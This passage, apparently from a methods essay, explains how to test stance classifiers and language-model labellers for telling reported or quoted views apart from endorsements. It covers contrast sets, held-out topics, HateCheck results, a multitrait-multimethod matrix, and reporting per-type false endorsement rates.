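| "Tell your councillor that the car ban will save lives." | Advocates | Favor |
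| "The car ban will save lives only on paper." | Criticises | Against |
| "'The car ban will save lives'? Nobody who walks here believes it." | Quotes to reject | Against |
| "The mayor is right that the car ban will save lives." | Reports and endorses | Favor |

On this set, the keyword rule labels every sentence favor, so it scores 3 out of 7, the same as a rule that always answers favor. The last sentence catches classifiers that have learned the opposite shortcut of labeling any mention of the mayor's opinion neutral. Such a classifier will get the second sentence right and the last one wrong. An evaluator should write similar sets with an opponent's claim, such as "the car ban will ruin the shops", since a classifier may handle reported support better than reported opposition.

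The strictest score is the share of sets in which every label is right, and it falls much faster than accuracy. If a classifier labels each text correctly 80% of the time and its errors are unrelated, it will get all seven texts right in only 21% of sets (0.8⁷). The strict score is useful because a researcher comparing reports with endorsements needs both labels to be right.

Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) developed this approach for ten existing benchmarks in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*. To build a contrast set, experts make small edits to a real test item that usually change the correct answer. Contrast consistency is the share of sets in which a model gets every item right, including the original.

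One of the ten benchmarks, PERSPECTRUM, concerns stance. In one item, the text says that school uniforms emphasise the social divisions they are supposed to eliminate, which opposes the claim that uniforms should be worn at school. Changing "worn" to "banned" in the claim makes the same text supportive. The language model RoBERTa was 90.3% accurate on the original items and 85.7% on the edited ones, and it got both versions right in 78.8% of the 217 sets. Human experts scored 91.5% on the originals and 90.3% on the edits, so the edited items were hardly harder for people.

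RoBERTa did well compared with models on other tasks, and some of those models lost up to 26 points. This is evidence that not every stance model ignores its target. But the uniform example tests only negation, and its correct labels are "for" and "against", so it can't show whether a model distinguishes a reported view from the author's own.

Gardner and colleagues recommend that the people who defined a task write its contrast sets, since they know what it is meant to capture. They advise writers to start from real test items and list in advance the distinctions they want to cover. Writers should also avoid checking a model's answers as they write, because the set would then reflect that model's mistakes. Most edits took one to three minutes, so 1,000 items would take roughly 17 to 50 hours.

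Yuan and colleagues ran into a related problem when they built a hard test from 319 tweets that three target-blind copies of BERT had all mislabelled. A fourth copy with a different random starting point scored 73.9 on them. That score is hard to reconcile with the first three copies all failing, but in any case the filtered tweets were not reliably difficult.

### Held-out topics

A classifier that passes all of these tests on the car ban might have learned something specific to car bans. *Cross-Target Stance Detection* (2024) distinguishes in-target evaluation, where the training and test texts share a target, from cross-target evaluation, where the test target is absent from training. When Yuan and colleagues trained BERT on the five SemEval-2016 targets and tested it on tweets about Donald Trump, it scored 28.1, compared with 69.2 on the targets it was trained on. CRAB scored highest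 on the Trump tweets, at 40.8.

A researcher who prompts a language model has no training set to hold topics out of, but rewriting the prompt until it labels the car ban texts correctly still fits it to those texts. The remedy is to write and adjust the prompt on some topics, then test it unchanged on others.

The wording of a prompt can greatly change a model's results. Pita compares studies that used models to detect appeals to authority in online comments. When the prompt asked a separate yes-or-no question about each moral theme, GPT-4 found about 15% of the comments that people had marked. When another prompt listed all the themes at once, the same model marked far too many comments, and only 13% to 19% of its labels were right. A passing result therefore applies only to the model and prompt tested, and changing either means testing again.

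The held-out topics should also differ in which side is more common. A rule that labels every text "favor" scores 90% on a topic where 90% of the texts endorse the target and 10% on a topic where 10% do. If most texts endorse the target in every test topic, the rule will score well on all of them.

### Functional test suites

Software engineers test a program by checking that specified inputs produce specified outputs, without examining the code. *Beyond Accuracy* (2020) applied this approach to language models with a method called CheckList, which organizes tests in a grid of abilities by types of test. In a user study, people with CheckList wrote more than twice as many tests and found almost three times as many bugs as people without it.

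HateCheck, on which Wang and Song tested their 2026 models, is the suite closest to what an endorsement test needs. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) chose its contents by reading earlier research and interviewing 21 employees of organisations that work on online hate. Several interviewees complained that moderation systems flag people who quote abuse to object to it. The suite has 3,728 short texts in 29 groups, 18 containing different kinds of hateful text and 11 containing harmless texts that resemble them. Two of the harmless groups are denouncements, one quoting the hateful statement ("Statements like ... are deeply hurtful") and one referring to it ("You have to stop calling ...").

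The researchers tested two copies of BERT trained on different collections of tweets, along with two commercial systems, Perspective and SiftNinja. The percentages of correct answers on four of the groups were:

| Type of text | BERT, first copy | BERT, second copy | Perspective | SiftNinja |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open hatred of a group | 88.6 | 90.7 | 98.6 | 7.9 |
| Negated hate ("No ... deserves to die") | 12.8 | 12.0 | 3.8 | 96.2 |
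| Denouncement that quotes hate | 26.6 | 32.9 | 15.6 | 79.8 |
| Denouncement that refers to hate | 29.1 | 29.8 | 18.4 | 79.4 |

On ordinary test data, the two copies of BERT had macro-F1 scores of 70.8 and 70.3, close to the best at the time, yet both mislabeled about seven in ten denouncements. SiftNinja seems to handle denouncements well because it flagged very little of anything, as the first row shows. It caught only 9% of the hateful texts overall.

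These systems date from 2020 and early 2021, and Wang and Song's models did far better. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) extended the suite to ten more languages and kept the denouncement tests. No suite as large and careful seems to exist for endorsement, but the design carries over directly. Each act in the matched set would have its own group of tests, and the targets would go where HateCheck puts the names of protected groups. Sarcasm and coded praise would need their own groups of tests.

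HateCheck's labels are unusually clear by design. Five people labelled each text, with a kappa of 0.93, and the researchers dropped every text on which fewer than four agreed with the intended label. They also left out humour, because people disagree about when jokes are hateful. This makes failures easy to interpret, but a classifier's score on such a suite doesn't show how it handles disputed texts.

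### Comparing measures of topic, sentiment and stance

The tests so far check individual labels. In *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (1959), Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed a way to examine a whole set of scores at once. Their premise is that any score reflects both the trait it is meant to measure and the method of measuring it. To separate the two, researchers have to measure several traits, each by several methods, and correlate all the scores with one another.

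One of their examples is a 1934 study in which schoolchildren rated each other's courtesy and honesty. The two sets of ratings correlated at 0.74, but the courtesy ratings correlated at only 0.13 with a word-association test of courtesy. The ratings mostly reflected what the pupils thought of each other in general.

Suppose a language model scores 500 posts for how much they are about the car ban (topic), how positive their tone is (sentiment) and how far they support the ban (stance). Trained annotators score the same posts on the same three traits. The correlations, which are invented, might be:

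| | Model: topic | Model: sentiment | Model: stance | People: topic | People: sentiment | People: stance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Model: topic** | (0.95) | | | | | |
| **Model: sentiment** | 0.30 | (0.93) | | | | |
| **Model: stance** | 0.62 | 0.71 | (0.94) | | | |
| **People: topic** | **0.80** | 0.15 | 0.45 | (0.90) | | |
| **People: sentiment** | 0.12 | **0.66** | 0.48 | 0.14 | (0.85) | |
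| **People: stance** | 0.25 | 0.40 | **0.52** | 0.20 | 0.42 | (0.82) |

The figures in brackets show each method's reliability, and the bold figures compare the two methods on the same trait. Campbell and Fiske set four conditions:

- **The bold figures should be clearly above zero.** They are, at 0.80, 0.66 and 0.52. This is convergent validity.
- **Each bold figure should exceed the correlations between different traits measured by different methods in its row and column.** For stance, 0.52 has to beat 0.25 and 0.40 in its row and 0.45 and 0.48 in its column. It does, but only just.
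- **Each bold figure should also exceed the correlations between that trait and the others measured by the same method.** Here the model's stance score fails. It correlates at 0.71 with the model's own sentiment score and 0.62 with its topic score, both higher than its 0.52 with people's stance scores.
- **The traits should be related in the same order throughout.** They are, since sentiment and stance always correlate most strongly and topic and sentiment least.

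The model's agreement with people on stance (0.52) and its reliability (0.94) don't show whether its stance score measures stance alone. The rest of the matrix suggests that this score largely reflects a general reaction to the post, which also affects the model's other two scores. People's scores have much less of this, with stance and topic correlating at only 0.20.

Traits can correlate highly even when they are measured accurately. If nearly everyone who writes about the ban supports it, topic and stance will correlate in any accurate measure, so the evaluator should include posts from opponents and neutral reporters. The methods also need to be reasonably independent. Pita cites a study by Matz and colleagues in which ChatGPT and human raters judged from transcripts whether speed-daters were attracted to each other. The model's ratings correlated with people's at 0.21 to 0.35, but both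 sets of ratings correlated at only about 0.12 with whether the daters exchanged contact details. Both the model and the people had wrongly taken negative wording as a sign of rejection. If annotators and a model both take the mayor's claim for the reporter's view, their agreement will likewise look like validity. Asking writers for their own views would be a useful third method.

The matrix is still in use. Marsh et al. have extended it using latent correlations, which account for each measure's unreliability. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) applies the same reasoning to 56 benchmarks, checking whether those that supposedly test the same ability rank models more similarly than those that test different abilities.

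### What researchers check at present

Social scientists who use language models to label text seldom run such tests. In *Validating LLMs in social science*, Desai, Card and Jacobs (2026) reviewed 2,143 papers published in leading journals between 2022 and late 2025 and found 27 that had prompted a language model to measure a social concept. Those papers contained 50 measurement tasks.

For about three quarters of the 50 tasks, researchers compared the model's output with another measure of the same concept, usually human labels. They reported no validation for eight tasks and only one kind for 28 of the other 42. For 29 tasks, they named the concept they were measuring in a word or short phrase without defining it. One comparison used hand labels for only 50 of 68,000 posts.

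Checks that a measure is distinct from related measures were rare. For a model that labels whether residents feel unsafe in their neighbourhood, Desai and colleagues suggest a test on answers that complain about the neighbourhood but not about safety. The equivalent matched-text test for the car ban would use posts that complain about traffic without mentioning the ban.

None of the annotation practitioners interviewed for *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) reported assessing discriminant validity either. This may be partly because comparing a model with existing labels is quick, while the other tests require someone to write new texts, though writing a few dozen matched texts takes only an afternoon.

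Pita proposes a different kind of evidence, which comes from splitting the concept into yes-or-no questions. Each answer must be backed by a passage from the text, and an explicit rule combines the answers. Pita's example is a moral concern with suffering. One of the questions is whether the writer takes an evaluative stance toward the suffering, which excludes a clinical report of an injury. A stance label can be split in the same way. The questions would be whether the text addresses the car ban, whether it contains a judgment in the ban's favor, and whether the author presents that judgment as his or her own. The rule would return "favor" only if all three answers were yes.

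Pita would then fit a statistical model to human labels to see how much weight each question carries. If the first question carried nearly all the weight, the human labels would mostly reflect the topic. If the third carried none, annotators were probably counting reported views, as the SemEval-2016 instructions required. The method can therefore expose bad human labels as well as a bad classifier. However, it is still a proposal, and Pita leaves the demonstration to a later paper. A model can also answer the third question wrongly and quote a passage in support, so each question still needs its own matched texts.

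### What to report

The most useful figure for anyone counting endorsements is the false endorsement rate (the false-positive rate for favor), which evaluators should report separately for each type of text. With 100 test items of each type, the results might be:

| Type of text | Labelled favor | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Plain notices | 10% | 6–17% |
| Reports of a supporter's view | 30% | 22–40% |
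| Criticism | 3% | 1–8% |
| Supporter's words quoted to reject them | 25% | 18–34% |
| Genuine endorsements | 90% | 83–94% |

The average over the four non-endorsing types is 17%, which is a poor estimate for any one of them. A researcher studying a newspaper's reporting can expect a figure near 30%. The last row is included to catch classifiers that, like SiftNinja, rarely flag anything.

Evaluators should report results separately for texts on which annotators split, such as (c), which asserts a benefit but may not satisfy readers who want explicit support. They can publish the annotators' agreement on these items alone, then compare the model's labels with the full distribution of annotators' labels instead of a majority label that only three of five people chose. Leaving these items out, as HateCheck does, is reasonable for finding clear faults, but it would make a classifier's labels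 look more certain than readers' judgments are.

Studies should also report results for each topic, including the share of texts that endorse the view, and show the worst topic as prominently as the average. *A Repeated-Measurement Study for Cultural Analytics of English Song Lyrics* (2026) recommends reporting the model's version, the prompt, its consistency over repeated runs and its agreement with other models. In that study, five language models agreed with each other less than each agreed with itself over repeated runs, so one model's consistency is a poor guide to whether another model would find the same supporters.

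### The limits of invented tests

Invented texts are simpler than real ones. The average HateCheck item is under nine words long and tests one thing. A real article about the car ban may put the mayor's claim in its headline, quote a shopkeeper in the middle and end with the writer's own opinion. A classifier could label every sentence in the matched set correctly and still misread such an article. Editing real posts, as Gardner and colleagues recommend, reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it.

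Published tests also become less reliable over time. HateCheck's texts have been online since 2020, so recent models may have been trained on them, and high scores may partly reflect memorization. Desai and colleagues describe one research team that searched a large collection of web pages for its own validation data to rule this out. Writing new items for each evaluation is simpler than running such a search.

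Gardner et al. and Röttger et al. both warn that their tests have only negative predictive power, meaning that a failure reveals a weakness but a pass does not establish an ability. This is partly a matter of statistics, since a classifier that makes no mistakes on 100 items of one type could still be wrong on about 3% of similar items. The larger problem is that nobody can list every type of text in advance.

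Passing a test suite also doesn't show how often a model will make mistakes on real posts, because the suite's writers chose how many items of each type to include. If the invented items were as hard as real ones, multiplying each type's false endorsement rate by its share of real posts and adding the results would give a rough forecast. Publishing a count of endorsements still requires checking the model against a random sample of real posts labelled by hand.
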